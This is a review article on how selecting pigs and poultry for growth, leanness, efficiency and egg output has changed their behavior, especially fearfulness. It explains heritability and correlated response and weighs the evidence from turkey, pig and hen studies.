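# Behavioral and temperament side effects of production selection in pigs and poultry

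## How selection for output can change traits nobody measures

Production selection means breeding farm animals from the individuals with the best records for growth, leanness, feed efficiency or egg number. Pig and poultry breeders have pursued it intensively since about the mid-twentieth century, and it has made meat and eggs far cheaper to produce. Over the same period, researchers and farmers have reported changes that nobody intended. Some are physical, such as weak legs, heart failure and poor fertility. Others are behavioral, such as fearfulness, aggression, tail biting in pigs, feather pecking in hens, and poorer maternal care. The behavioral changes are harder to trace to selection because breeders recorded weights and egg counts but seldom behavior.

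### What breeders selected for

Breeders of meat chickens, known as broilers, wanted fast growth, efficient use of feed and a high yield of meat. At first, they weighed every bird young and bred from the heaviest. Breeders of laying hens wanted eggs. Pig breeders wanted fast growth and thin backfat on as little feed as possible, and later larger litters as well. A program's breeding goal is the list of traits it tries to improve, with a weight on each. According to *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021), economic value historically drove these goals, and programs neglected traits that were difficult or costly to record.

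Selection greatly increased output. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) gives figures for broilers and pigs between 1960 and 1996. The review covers metabolism, reproduction and health, with little on behavior. *More Than Eggs* (Dudde, Krause and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for laying hens from the 1940s onward.

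| Animal and trait | Early in the record | Late in the record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch broilers, age at slaughter | 59 days | 44 days | Rauw and colleagues |
| Dutch broilers, weight at slaughter | 1.25 kg | 1.90 kg | Rauw and colleagues |
| Norwegian pigs, growth per day | 629 g | 962 g | Rauw and colleagues |
| Norwegian pigs, feed per kg of growth | 3.24 kg | 2.26 kg | Rauw and colleagues |
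| Laying hens, eggs per year | about 150 | about 300 | Dudde and colleagues |

Feed and housing improved too, so not all of this is genetic. To find the genetic share, researchers raise modern birds beside a control line, a population kept without selection. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* reports one such comparison, in which a broiler of the 2001 type weighed about 2.67 kg at 42 days and a bird from a 1957 control line weighed about 0.54 kg. In an earlier comparison of the same kind, genetics accounted for an estimated 85 to 90 percent of the gain in broiler weight.

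Breeders select within a very small population, the nucleus herd or flock. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* models a program with four nucleus lines, each of which breeds from 600 hens and 60 cocks per generation, or 2,640 birds in total. The breeder multiplies these lines and crosses them in pairs to get about 5.5 million parent birds, then mates the two crosses to get 500 million laying hens, which all inherit their genes from the nucleus birds. In broilers, genetic changes take at least four years to get from the nucleus to the farm, according to *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens*. Unwanted changes in the nucleus reach farms in the same way as wanted ones.

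Living conditions in the nucleus are also unusual. *Genetics of reproductive performance across Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome (PRRS) outbreak* describes pig nucleus farms as typically having strict biosecurity and keeping animals singly or in small groups. In the modeled layer program, the candidate hens spend their 32-week test in single cages, though the breeder also uses records from their crossbred half-sisters on commercial farms. A hen alone in a cage cannot peck a neighbor, and a breeder who looks only at her egg record cannot tell whether she would. Even the traits breeders record carry over imperfectly from the nucleus to commercial farms. *Opportunities to improve environmental sustainability of pork production through genetics* puts the average genetic correlation between purebred pigs in the nucleus and crossbred pigs on farms at 0.54 for reproduction and 0.66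 to 0.69 for other kinds of trait. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genes matter equally in both places.

### Heritability and genetic correlation

Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning those that parents pass on predictably. It excludes the effects of particular gene combinations, which break up in the next generation. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, gives the breeder's equation, in which the response to one generation of selection equals the heritability times the chosen parents' advantage over the population average. The heritability of growth in broilers is about 0.4, so if the parents outweigh the flock average by 100 grams, their chicks should outweigh it by about 40 grams.

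A heritability of 0.4 for body weight means that genetic differences account for 40 percent of the variation in weight among birds, not that genes produce 40 percent of each bird's weight. The figure applies only to one population in one environment. If a farmer makes feed and housing more uniform, environmental differences shrink and heritability goes up, even though no gene has changed.

The genetic correlation, written rg, measures how far the genetic influences on two traits go together, on a scale from -1 to +1. At +1 every genetic influence that raises one trait raises the other in step, and at 0 the two sets of influences are unrelated. It is easy to confuse with the correlation an observer sees in the barn, the phenotypic correlation rp, which mixes genes and surroundings. Rauw and colleagues write the relation as

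rp = h1 × h2 × rg + e1 × e2 × re

where re is the correlation that shared surroundings produce and each e is the square root of 1 - h² for that trait.

In a hypothetical pig herd, growth has a heritability of 0.4 and fearfulness 0.2. The genetic correlation between them is +0.2, so genes for fast growth tend slightly to go with genes for fear. The environmental correlation is -0.3, because pigs in good pens both grow better and stay calmer. Together these give an observed correlation of about -0.15. The fast growers therefore tend to be slightly calmer, but breeding from them makes the herd more fearful because the genetic correlation is positive.

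### The formula for correlated response

A correlated response is the genetic change in one trait caused by selection on another. The standard prediction for one generation is

CR = i × h1 × h2 × rg × σp2

- CR is the change in the average of trait 2, the trait nobody selected on.
- i is the intensity of selection: how far the chosen parents stand above all the candidates in trait 1, counted in standard deviations.
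- h1 and h2 are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- rg is the genetic correlation between the traits.
- σp2 is the standard deviation of trait 2 as observed in the population.

In the formula, the chosen parents are i standard deviations better in trait 1. Only part of that advantage is genetic, and multiplying by h1 gives that part in genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by rg converts it into a genetic shift in trait 2. The last two terms, h2 × σp2, equal one genetic standard deviation of trait 2, so multiplying by them expresses the shift in ordinary units such as seconds or wound scores.

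If a breeder keeps the fastest-growing fifth of the invented pigs above (i = 1.4), fearfulness rises by about 0.08 standard deviations per generation, which nobody would notice by eye. After ten generations, if the parameters held steady, the shift would be about 0.8 standard deviations. If 5 percent of the original herd had been fearful enough to cause trouble, about 20 percent would be by then.

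The formula does not require a record of trait 2, so the trait responds whether or not anyone measures it. Recording it makes it possible to estimate rg and so predict the change. If the trait is unrecorded, its genetic correlations in the breeding population are unknown. The direction of the change is then also unknown, because every other term in the formula is positive when the breeder selects for higher values of trait 1.

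Genetic correlations (rg) are hard to estimate even when the traits are recorded. Hill calls the literature "awash with poor estimates" and notes that an analysis of four traits involves 30 variances and covariances, even if it includes only additive genetic effects, the shared environment of siblings and a residual. Rauw and colleagues add that genetic correlations differ between populations because they depend on how common each gene variant is. Selection changes those frequencies, so an estimate from one decade may be inaccurate in the next.

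### Why the genes for two traits go together

Geneticists recognize two ways that selection for one trait can change another. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects both traits. In chickens, for example, the gene PMEL17 affects both the black pigment in the plumage and the bird's risk of being feather-pecked (Jensen 2023, *Domestication, selection, behaviour and welfare of animals*). In linkage, two genes sit close together on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together. Jensen thinks linkage is probably why one limited region of chicken chromosome 1 affects growth, reproduction and fear-related behavior.

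Chromosomes exchange segments when animals form eggs and sperm, so linked genes separate over enough generations, and a breeder can hope to find fast-growing birds without the unwanted trait. The effects of a single pleiotropic gene cannot be separated this way, although other genes may compensate for the unwanted ones. Telling linkage from pleiotropy takes a lot of work. Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, bred red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, for high or low fear of humans over eight generations and then crossed the two lines. The genome regions that influenced tameness overlapped with those for anxious behavior and brain proportions, but the researchers could not say whether the same genes were responsible or different genes located close together.

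Pleiotropy is probably common and probably affects behavior too. Hill cites a study of more than 200 mouse lines, each with one gene disabled, in which 19 percent of the lines moved abnormally in an open arena. If roughly a fifth of arbitrarily chosen genes can disturb one simple behavior, strong selection on growth, which involves very many genes, will probably affect some behavior. But we cannot infer from this which behavior will change or by how much.

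A third idea, the resource allocation hypothesis, is meant to explain why the pattern occurs. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and what it uses for one function it cannot use for another. Selection for output favors animals that put an unusually large share into muscle or eggs, leaving less for fighting infection, moving about and coping with stress. Rauw and colleagues, building on work by Goddard and Beilharz in the 1970s, argued that the traits left out of the breeding goal would most likely lose resources first. If this is true, breeders could anticipate side effects in traits they had never recorded.

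The evidence gives little support to the hypothesis that high-output animals use less energy to keep their bodies running. In *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?*, Douhard, Douhard and colleagues (2021) gathered selection experiments and breed comparisons that had measured this energy use. In 10 of 21 comparisons of fast and slow growers, there was no detectable difference. Fast-growing poultry did use less in about two thirds of the cases, but fast-growing pigs used more in all four studies, and so did the more productive breeding females in all six. The likely explanation is that farm animals with plentiful feed just eat more. Selection for feed efficiency did generally lower maintenance energy use, but without consistent harm to health or later reproduction.

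One behavioral prediction held. In every experiment that measured physical activity, animals that ate less for their output also moved less, and Douhard and colleagues call reduced activity probably the most obvious side effect of selection for feed efficiency. But activity is a special case because moving uses energy directly. The hypothesis's implications for fear are much less clear. A hen that puts all her energy into eggs might be calmer because fleeing uses a lot of energy, or she might be easier to alarm because she has no reserves for coping with stress. The hypothesis is similarly ambiguous about tail biting and poor mothering.

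Because brain tissue uses a lot of energy, Dudde and colleagues expected hens from high-output lines to learn worse than hens from moderate ones. They trained 61 hens to peck at a red or a green bar on a touchscreen for wheat. More of the high-output hens reached the learning criteria, and they needed fewer choices to master the first task and to stop pecking once the reward ended. The researchers then suggested that hens under energetic strain may benefit from finding food quickly. That may be true, but a hypothesis that fits both worse and better learning gives breeders little basis for predicting either. Tame junglefowl also did not behave as expected. They grow larger and lay larger eggs than fearful ones, but *Activity, social and sexual behaviour in Red Junglefowl* reports that they did not move less, although the researchers had expected them to save energy that way.

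### When a change is a true side effect

A behavioral change is a side effect of production selection if selecting for an output trait altered the inherited tendency behind the behavior, and nobody was selecting for the behavior itself. Four other things can be mistaken for such a side effect.

Breeders may have wanted the change. A hen that stops laying to sit on her eggs costs money, so broodiness may have declined because breeders deliberately culled broody hens, or because they selected for egg number, which broodiness directly reduces. Breeders may also have selected for tameness, since people have preferred manageable animals for thousands of years. Ruling this out requires knowing what breeders selected for, and company records are rarely public.

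A change in behavior may be due to the animals' surroundings rather than their genetics. Farms became barer and more crowded in the same decades in which output rose, and a pig with nothing to root in may chew its neighbor's tail whatever its ancestry. Raising both genetic types together, in the same pens on the same feed, helps separate the two causes. Even then, both may contribute, because an inherited difference may appear only in poor conditions. The causes are hard to separate in broiler parents, whose inherited appetite and growth are so strong that farmers restrict their feed to keep them fertile, and the resulting hunger affects their behavior.

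Chance is a third possibility. In a small closed population, genetic drift makes some gene variants common and eliminates others at random, so two lines will diverge in many traits without any selection. Differences can also arise by chance from which animals are sampled for testing. The study *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour* began by sorting junglefowl into fearful and fearless groups, and in that founding generation the groups also differed in how far they moved in a test of their urge to rejoin other birds. Five generations later, the lines still differed in fear of humans, but the difference in movement was no longer significant. Replicate lines are the best protection against mistaking chance differences for effects of selection. If three separately selected lines all change in the same direction and their control lines do not, drift is a poor explanation.

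Finally, a difference between lines may be older than modern breeding. Brown and white laying hens respond differently in fear tests, and *Effects of Maternal Stress on Measures of Anxiety and Fearfulness* notes that this could come from selection for production or from separate ancestry, since the commercial brown lines descend from the Rhode Island Red and the white ones from the White Leghorn. Dudde and colleagues addressed this by using a high-output and a moderate-output line of each color, so that an effect of output had to appear in both colors. This design is much better than comparing two breeds, but both high-output lines came from one breeding company and both moderate-output lines from a research institute's stock. Any other difference between those two sources would look like an effect of egg output.

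### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

The order below follows one criterion: how well the evidence isolates an inherited change that selection on output brought about.

The first evidence to consider is a comparison between a selected line and a control line from the same stock, because the experimenter controls the starting point, the trait under selection and the environment. Rauw and colleagues cite a turkey line selected for weight at 16 weeks. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8 percent of that line died, against 1.6 percent of the control line. Such experiments are expensive, and those on large animals tend to be small and short. They also show what selection can do under the experimenter's conditions, which may differ from those breeding companies used. The results also depend on which output trait is selected. In one broiler study, 28 percent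 of males from a line selected for body weight had a severe leg-bone disorder, against 3 percent from a line selected for feed conversion.

Control lines vary a good deal in quality. Some experiments have none and instead breed one line for more of a trait and another for less, so a difference between the two doesn't show which line changed. In others, the control line is not the ancestor of the selected line. For example, researchers raised a 1991 commercial broiler alongside the 1957 control line. By 42 days, 9.7 percent of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2 percent of the control birds, but the two lines came from different populations. *A comparative study of acute-phase protein concentrations* used better-matched broiler lines from the 1970s, the 1990s and the present, which share one lineage.

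Genetic correlations within a population rank second. They come from the animals of interest, often in large numbers and on working farms. In an analysis of 23,975 boars, genes for thinner fat were associated with genes for worse legs, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude. Such correlations can be used to predict the effects of further selection, but they cannot show that past selection had those effects, because the correlations may have been different then. They also cannot be calculated unless someone has recorded the second trait.

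Records can hide a genetic correlation when the animals with the problem are missing from them. On two farms that selected pigs for fast growth and low backfat, researchers looked for a genetic link between those traits and a long delay before a sow's next litter. They found no clear link among sows that farrowed again. When they added sows that had been culled after weaning a normal litter, assuming that these had failed to come back into heat, the link became consistently unfavorable and mostly significant. The result depends on that assumption about the culled sows.

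Breed comparisons are weaker evidence of what selection for output does. They can show that a difference is inherited, provided the animals were raised together, and the behavioral literature contains many of them because they are cheap. But two breeds differ in thousands of genes and centuries of history, as well as in output. Testing more birds does not help much, because a hundred hens from each of two breeds still amount to a single comparison of breeds. Comparing a modern layer with a junglefowl is the extreme case, because several thousand years of domestication separate them.

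Farm surveys rank last on this criterion, though they are the only source that shows how common a behavior is where the animals live. Management, herd size, season, age and breed vary from farm to farm, usually together, and statistical correction can account only for what someone recorded. A thirty-year rise in reported tail biting across a country's farms would be a good reason to start a selection experiment, but a change in the pigs, the flooring, or how carefully farmers report bitten tails could explain it equally well.

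## Fearfulness and excitability

Fearfulness is an animal's lasting tendency to be easily frightened, whereas fear is a reaction to danger. Researchers can only infer fearfulness from an animal's responses in standard tests, and the results for selected animals conflict. Turkeys bred for weight appear more fearful than unselected turkeys, but pigs bred for feed efficiency appear less fearful than inefficient pigs on most measures. Part of this conflict is about how to interpret the tests.

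### Fear, activity, excitability and coping style

Activity is how much an animal moves, whatever the reason. Excitability is how strongly it reacts to handling or disturbance. An excitable pig may be fearful, or it may have grown up in a bare pen and met few people. Coping style is how an animal responds to a threat. Proactive animals fight or flee, and reactive animals keep still. The usual measure in pigs is the backtest, in which a handler lays a piglet on its back and records how much it struggles. According to Rydhmer (2021), in *Advances in understanding the genetics of pig behaviour*, the result is heritable, and it is a better indicator of how pigs react to frightening situations than of how likely they are to attack others.

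A motionless animal may be calm or terrified. Rauw, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, argue that coping style and fearfulness are separate dimensions. They cite an experiment with rats bred for high or low anxiety. The high-anxiety rats were reactive and the low-anxiety rats were proactive, but the low-anxiety rats released more stress hormone. A low hormone level is therefore weak evidence of low fear unless the animal's behavior also suggests low fear.

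Fearfulness is partly inherited, so selection for output could change it. *Genetic associations between human-directed behavior and intraspecific social aggression in growing pigs* (Desire, Calderón Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports heritable differences in how strongly pigs withdrew from an approaching person and how often they tried to escape from a weighing crate. Campo and Carnicer (1993) selected hens directly against fear for one generation in *Realized heritability of tonic immobility in White Leghorn hens*. They ran the experiment eight times, each time with 76 hens and an unselected control group, and bred from the least fearful 21 percent. The realized heritability (the offspring's change divided by the parents' advantage) was 0.32, not far below the heritability of growth in broilers.

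### How the tests work

| Test | What the tester does | Response usually read as fear | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic immobility (birds) | Holds the bird on its back, then lets go | Lying still for a long time | Weak legs or a heavy body |
| Open field | Puts the animal alone in an empty arena | Standing still and silent | Low general activity, or little urge to rejoin the group |
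| Novel object | Places something unfamiliar nearby | Keeping away | Little curiosity |
| Human approach | Stands or squats near the animal | Keeping or moving away | Earlier handling, or difficulty in walking |
| Weighing crate | Scores movement or escape attempts during weighing | Struggling | The room a large pig has to move |

Tonic immobility is a state of stillness that brief restraint induces in birds, probably as a last defense against a predator that has caught them. Recoquillay, Leterrier and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of Phenotypic and Genetic Relationships between Sociality, Emotional Reactivity and Production*, tested quail chicks by holding each one on its back in a U-shaped cradle for ten seconds and timing how long it took to get up. A chick still lying there after five minutes scored 300 seconds, and one that would not lie still after five attempts scored zero.

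Body weight can distort fear tests in either direction. A heavy bird with bad legs gets up slowly after tonic immobility, so it looks fearful. The same bird may look calm when a person approaches because it has trouble walking away. *Welfare-Related Behaviors in Chickens* (Meuser, Weinhold and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study in which slow-growing broilers avoided people more than fast-growing ones did. The fast growers may have been less afraid or just less mobile.

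Inactivity is similarly hard to interpret. Researchers usually take movement in the open-field test as a sign of confidence, but an animal may also run about because it is looking for its companions, and one bred to waste little energy may stand still whether or not it is frightened. Pajor, Busse and colleagues (2000), in *The Effect of Selection for Lean Growth on Swine Behavior and Welfare*, cite work showing that the human approach test is reliable in pigs only in a familiar arena and after the animal has had time to settle. Many of the experiments below used an unfamiliar arena.

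### Body weight in turkeys and quail

The best evidence that production selection increased fear comes from turkeys. In *Direct and correlated responses to long-term selection for increased body weight*, Nestor, Noble and colleagues (1996) describe a line they had selected for weight at 16 weeks over 28 generations, alongside the random-bred flock it came from. The heavier birds ate in longer bouts, walked less well and were less resistant to two infectious diseases.

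*Range and Confinement Rearing of 4 Genetic Lines of Turkeys* (Noble et al., 1996) compared a line selected for body weight, a line selected for thick shanks and two random-bred control lines, dating from 1966 and 1986. All the birds grew up mixed together indoors for eight weeks. Half of each family then moved to a large outdoor range and the other half to a large indoor pen. Selection for weight had made tonic immobility, a fear response, easier to induce and longer, and had shortened the birds' walking bouts. The lines differed in the same way outdoors and indoors, so confinement does not explain the difference.

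The control lines make this strong evidence, but the study had only one weight-selected line, so genetic drift remains a possible cause. Poor walking may also have prolonged the immobility, because a turkey with bad legs takes longer to stand up. Bad legs are a weaker explanation for how easily the immobility was induced, although a weak bird may also struggle less.

In a later open-field test, reported in *Fear in turkeys, implications for productivity and wellbeing*, Erasmus, Lee and colleagues put males of a fast-growing commercial strain and a slower-growing random-bred line alone in an arena for ten minutes, at about eleven weeks of age. They then sorted the birds of each strain into an inactive and an active group. The inactive group held 30 of 43 commercial birds and 23 of 46 random-bred ones. This difference could be due to chance, and because the researchers sorted each strain separately,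 "inactive" may not mean the same number of steps in both. Within each strain, the inactive birds weighed no more than the active ones, so weight alone does not seem to have kept them still.

In quail, weight is linked to tonic immobility even in birds too young for bad legs to matter much. Recoquillay and colleagues crossed two lines that differed in how strongly chicks try to rejoin a group, and tested 912 birds of the second generation. Tonic immobility at nine or ten days had a genetic correlation of 0.76 with weight at 17 days and 0.79 with weight at 65 days. If those figures held in a commercial flock, selecting for weight would raise fearfulness quickly. But hens with genes for laying more eggs tended to react less to a novel object, with a correlation of 0.61 in magnitude. The population descends from sixteen founders of two unusual lines, so the exact figures probably do not apply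 elsewhere.

### Leanness in pigs

Reports of nervous lean pigs came first from slaughterhouses. *Effect of genetics on handling and CO2 stunning of pigs* (Grandin, 1992) drew on observations in fourteen plants in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany. The difficult pigs overreacted to touch, refused to leave the group and kept backing out of the single-file chute. Grandin estimated that they made up 5 percent of pigs in the American Midwest and 30 percent on the East Coast. In a report by the farm news service Farmscape more than thirty years later, Grandin recalled that breeding lean hybrids in the 1980s for rapid gain, a giant loin and thin backfat had produced a "hyper excitable tail biting fighter."

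These accounts come from someone who saw a great many pigs, but they cannot isolate the effect of selection. Pigs at a slaughter plant have just been through loading and transport, and the breeding of the hybrids was a trade secret. Grandin also blamed barren pens, and recommended giving pigs rubber hoses to play with. *Dealing with Excitable Pigs* likewise attributes excitability both to selection for leanness and rapid gain and to a lack of stimulation indoors. The most telling observation is from one German plant, where the heavily muscled German Landrace were more excitable than the Dutch Landrace, but the two populations have separate histories.

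The halothane stress gene confounds the older reports. Pigs with two copies react badly to stress and, according to *The Porcine Stress Gene*, have 2.7 to 4.0 percent more lean. The excitability of the leanest pigs may therefore have come from this one gene and not from leanness in general. In a 2000 update, Grandin wrote that American companies that had reduced or eliminated the gene now had calmer pigs.

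Pajor and colleagues at Purdue University noted in 2000 that these "anecdotal reports" had received little scientific study. Their group had begun to test lines of high and low lean growth. The early study was small, with two groups of 12 pigs tested at 44 days of age, according to *Sew and Genetic Lines*. The low-lean pigs moved more in the open field, which *Differences in behavior between genetic lines* interprets as less anxiety. In another Purdue comparison, high-lean pigs took longer to come within half a meter of a person, did so less often and stayed for less time, but the lines did not differ on any open-field measure. The evidence for greater fear in lean pigs therefore came from the open field in one experiment and from the response to a person in the other.

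Torrey, Weaver and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluating Differences in Stress Levels in Lean Growth Versus Control Landrace Pigs*, used a better design, with two lines from the same stock. Daryl Kuhlers of Auburn University had selected one Landrace line for a larger loin muscle over six generations, and the other was its control line. The researchers compared 30 selected and 32 control females. The lean pigs had about 21 percent more serotonin in their blood. Serotonin also acts as a signal between nerve cells, but it is not a measure of fear, and the researchers were mainly interested in it as a possible sign of aggression.

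Genetic correlations within a population suggest that selection for leanness makes pigs slightly more active on the weighing scale, while selection for growth has a larger effect in the opposite direction. In *Estimates of genetic parameters among scale activity scores, growth, and fatness*, how much a pig moved on the scale had a heritability of 0.23. Its genetic correlation was -0.38 with body weight and between -0.11 and -0.16 with backfat. By the formula for correlated response, breeding from the heaviest fifth of pigs would lower the activity score by about 0.19 standard deviations per generation, and breeding from the fifth with the thinnest backfat would raise it by 0.06 or 0.07. A program that selected for both fast growth and thin backfat might therefore produce pigs that were calmer on the scale, depending on how much weight it gave to each trait. Some of the correlation with body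 weight may arise because bigger pigs have less room to move on the scale.

### Feed efficiency in pigs and hens

Residual feed intake is the feed an animal eats beyond what its size and growth predict, so a low value means high efficiency. Researchers at Iowa State University bred one line of Yorkshire pigs for low residual feed intake and another for high. *Effects of Genetic Selection for Residual Feed Intake on Behavioral Reactivity* (Colpoys, Abell and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of 40 castrated males from the eighth generation of each line. Each pig spent ten minutes alone with a person in an arena and, on another occasion, ten minutes with an orange traffic cone.

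| Measure | Efficient line | Inefficient line |
|---|---|---|
| Times frozen, with person | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Times frozen, with cone | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Escape attempts, with person | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Time to make contact, with person | 48 seconds longer | |
| Time to make contact, with cone | 52 seconds longer | |

The efficient pigs also defecated less, moved their heads less and crossed fewer of the zones marked on the floor. Colpoys and colleagues concluded that they were less reactive, and Rydhmer calls them calmer in a review. But the efficient pigs also took longer to approach, which is usually interpreted in these tests as a sign of greater fear. Low activity may explain the delay. It could also explain the fewer zone crossings, in which case they are not evidence about fear. The freezing and the escape attempts are better evidence, because low activity alone gives a pig no reason to freeze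 less often.

The next generation gave a weaker result. Colpoys, Abell and colleagues (2015), in *Feed efficiency effects on barrow and gilt behavioral reactivity to novel stimuli*, tested another 40 pigs per line, this time of both sexes. Efficient pigs again made fewer attempts to escape from the cone (0.97 versus 2.08), but they now turned their heads more often. They also touched the person and the cone less often. Across individual pigs, those with lower residual feed intake were less likely to freeze at the cone but more likely to try to escape from it, even though the efficient line made fewer escape attempts. The researchers called the differences "subtle" and saw no effect on welfare.

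A French experiment with Large White pigs provides an independent check. According to *Review. Divergent selection for residual feed intake in the growing pig*, nine generations of selection left the two lines 165 grams per day apart in residual feed intake. Meunier-Salaün, Guérin and colleagues (2014), in *Divergent selection for residual feed intake in group-housed growing pigs*, studied the seventh generation in six batches of 48 pigs. The efficient pigs stood for 35 minutes less per day, which accounted for 14 percent of the difference in energy intake between the lines. The researchers also put unfamiliar objects in the home pen, and Rydhmer reports that the lines responded no differently. Females investigated the objects about twice as much as castrated males, so the test was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

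The efficient pigs were thus reliably less active in both countries, but not reliably less fearful. Neither comparison had an unselected control line, so selection may have changed the inefficient pigs rather than the efficient ones.

The Purdue and Iowa State researchers also interpreted movement in opposite ways. The Purdue group took more movement around the arena as a sign of less anxiety, while the Iowa State group took fewer zone crossings as a sign of less reactivity. If each group had used the other's interpretation, the first Purdue study would have found lean pigs calm, and the zone counts at Iowa State would have made efficient pigs look anxious.

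The evidence in hens is older and points toward less fear in efficient birds. Braastad and Katle (1989), cited in a 2017 review by Rauw and colleagues, found that hens from a highly efficient population showed less escape behavior than hens from an inefficient one. Other work from the same group found that efficient birds were less sensitive to disturbances around them. Efficient hens also rested more, so here too the differences may reflect lower activity rather than less fear.

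### Stress hormones in pigs bred from stored semen

Stored semen lets researchers study the effects of commercial breeding without a selection experiment. In *Estimation of genetic trends from 1977 to 2000 for stress-responsive systems*, Foury, Tribout and colleagues (2009) used frozen semen to compare French pigs descended from boars born in 1977 with pigs descended from boars born between 1998 and 2000. The two groups lived at the same time under the same test conditions.

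*Estimation of genetic trends in French Large White pigs* compared descendants of 17 boars representing 1977 with descendants of 23 boars representing 1998. From the offspring in each group, the researchers picked 15 males and 90 females at random and mated them to produce about 1,000 pigs for growth and carcass tests. Because half of the genes in both groups came from the sows of the first cross, the difference between the groups shows only about half of the genetic change between the two generations of boars.

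Foury and colleagues found that both Large White and Landrace pigs had become leaner. In Large Whites, urinary concentrations of cortisol and adrenaline-type hormones had fallen, and leaner pigs had less cortisol. In Landrace pigs, the hormone concentrations had not changed. These results are evidence against the view that breeding for leanness generally makes pigs more stressed, but they do not show that Large Whites became less fearful. Cortisol also affects how the body stores fat and breaks down protein, so selection against fat could lower it directly. A behavior test on the same pigs would have been far more informative about fear than the hormone and carcass measurements.

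### Layer hybrids and dual-purpose hens

Breeders select dual-purpose chickens for both eggs and meat, so these birds lay fewer eggs than specialized layers. If selection for egg number has made hens fearful, dual-purpose hens should be calmer. Meuser and colleagues compared 714 chicks of a layer hybrid (Lohmann Brown) with 844 of a dual-purpose hybrid (Lohmann Dual) and 458 of an old German breed (Rhinelander). Every week until week 19, they counted how many birds came close to a colored wooden shape and how many stayed within an arm's length of a squatting person.

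The layers were the least fearful on nearly every measure. In the first ten weeks, for every 10 layers that approached the object, about 7 dual-purpose birds and 7 Rhinelanders did. Slightly more dual-purpose birds than layers stayed near the person in that period, but from week 11 more layers did. For every 10 layers that stayed near the person, only about one Rhinelander did. The researchers had expected the dual-purpose birds to be calmer than the layers, because Giersberg and colleagues had found that when they compared the same dual-purpose hybrid with a layer hybrid from week 21 to week 69.

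Age may explain the contradiction, as Meuser and colleagues suggest. Sex may also explain it, because their birds were all cockerels from week 11 onward, and results from cockerels are weak evidence about laying hens. Each breed also had only one pen, so the design cannot separate the effects of breed and pen. In the first ten weeks, there were about 21 layers, 25 dual-purpose birds and 14 Rhinelanders per square meter. The researchers adjusted for crowding statistically but acknowledge that they could not fully separate its effect from that of breed. Together, the two studies do not show that selection for eggs changed fearfulness in either direction.

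### Mapping growth and fear in crossed chickens

Researchers can find the chromosome regions involved by crossing red junglefowl with White Leghorns, then mating the hybrid offspring with each other. Each second-generation bird inherits its own mixture of junglefowl and Leghorn segments. The researchers weigh the birds, test them for fear and determine which versions each bird carries at markers along every chromosome. If birds with two Leghorn copies at one marker differ in weight from birds with two junglefowl copies, a gene near that marker probably affects growth. Researchers locate genes for fear by comparing fear scores in the same way.

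A region of chromosome 1 affects both growth and fear-related behavior, so a genetic connection between the two is plausible. But researchers cannot use a second-generation cross to distinguish pleiotropy, where one gene affects both traits, from linkage, where separate genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Junglefowl and Leghorn chromosomes go through only one round of exchanging segments, when the hybrid parents form eggs and sperm, so the second generation inherits long blocks with hundreds of genes each. A growth gene at one end of a block and a fear gene at the other would give nearly the same result as a single gene affecting both traits.

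Further generations of crossing would break up the blocks and might separate the two effects, though two very close genes could still look like a single gene. The high correlations in quail have the same limitation because they also come from the second generation of a cross. The junglefowl cross also reflects differences that date back to domestication.

### Does selection for efficiency continue domestication?

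Rauw and colleagues proposed in 2017 that selection for production reduces fear and activity, at least to some extent. Domesticated animals are less aggressive and less active than their wild ancestors, and they release less stress hormone. In foxes bred for tameness, cortisol had dropped to about a third of its earlier level at rest and a fifth under stress by the 45th generation. The researchers apply the resource allocation hypothesis, which in this case holds that domestication moved energy from vigilance, fighting and searching for food into production. They expect further production gains to reduce activity and fear again where feed is limited or breeders select for efficiency.

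The prediction about activity has the most support. Efficient hens and pigs moved less in several experiments, which agrees with the review by Douhard and colleagues. The stress hormone results mostly fit the hypothesis too. Efficient pigs, sheep and chickens released less cortisol or its bird equivalent after an injection of the hormone that triggers its release, although the response lasted longer in the chickens. However, this injection tests the adrenal gland and bypasses the brain's assessment of whether something is frightening. For fear itself, the supporting evidence comes mainly from the Iowa pigs and a few old experiments with hens, and the French pigs did not show the expected difference.

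According to the proposal, selection for efficiency also favors reactive animals, but the evidence for this is contradictory. Reactive animals typically keep still under threat and release a lot of stress hormone. The efficient pigs froze less and tended to release less of the hormone. Rauw and colleagues addressed the conflict over hormones by treating fearfulness as separate from coping style and proposing that domestication selected for animals that were both passive and unafraid. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a passive animal is now consistent with it whether its hormone levels are high or low.

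The weight-selected turkeys look like a counterexample because they were more fearful, although they walked in shorter bouts, as the hypothesis would predict. One could reply that they were selected for weight rather than efficiency and had no shortage of feed. Rauw and colleagues also mention lean pigs with more fear, and they allow that the trend may depend on genotype and social environment. For instance, breeding for the performance of whole groups has reduced fear-related behavior in hens. With that many exceptions, "further domestication" is a description of some of the results but has little predictive value. Rauw and colleagues propose testing it with a selection experiment for efficiency that tracks activity, aggression, fear, stress hormones and serotonin together. The experiment would need an unselected control line and preferably replicate lines.

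Findings on serotonin are still open to interpretation. Tame foxes and rats have more serotonin in parts of the brain, so Rauw and colleagues treat high levels as a mark of domestication. Torrey and colleagues found higher levels in the blood of lean pigs and suspected a link to aggression. Blood levels may not match brain levels, and neither research team could tell from serotonin alone whether a pig was calm.

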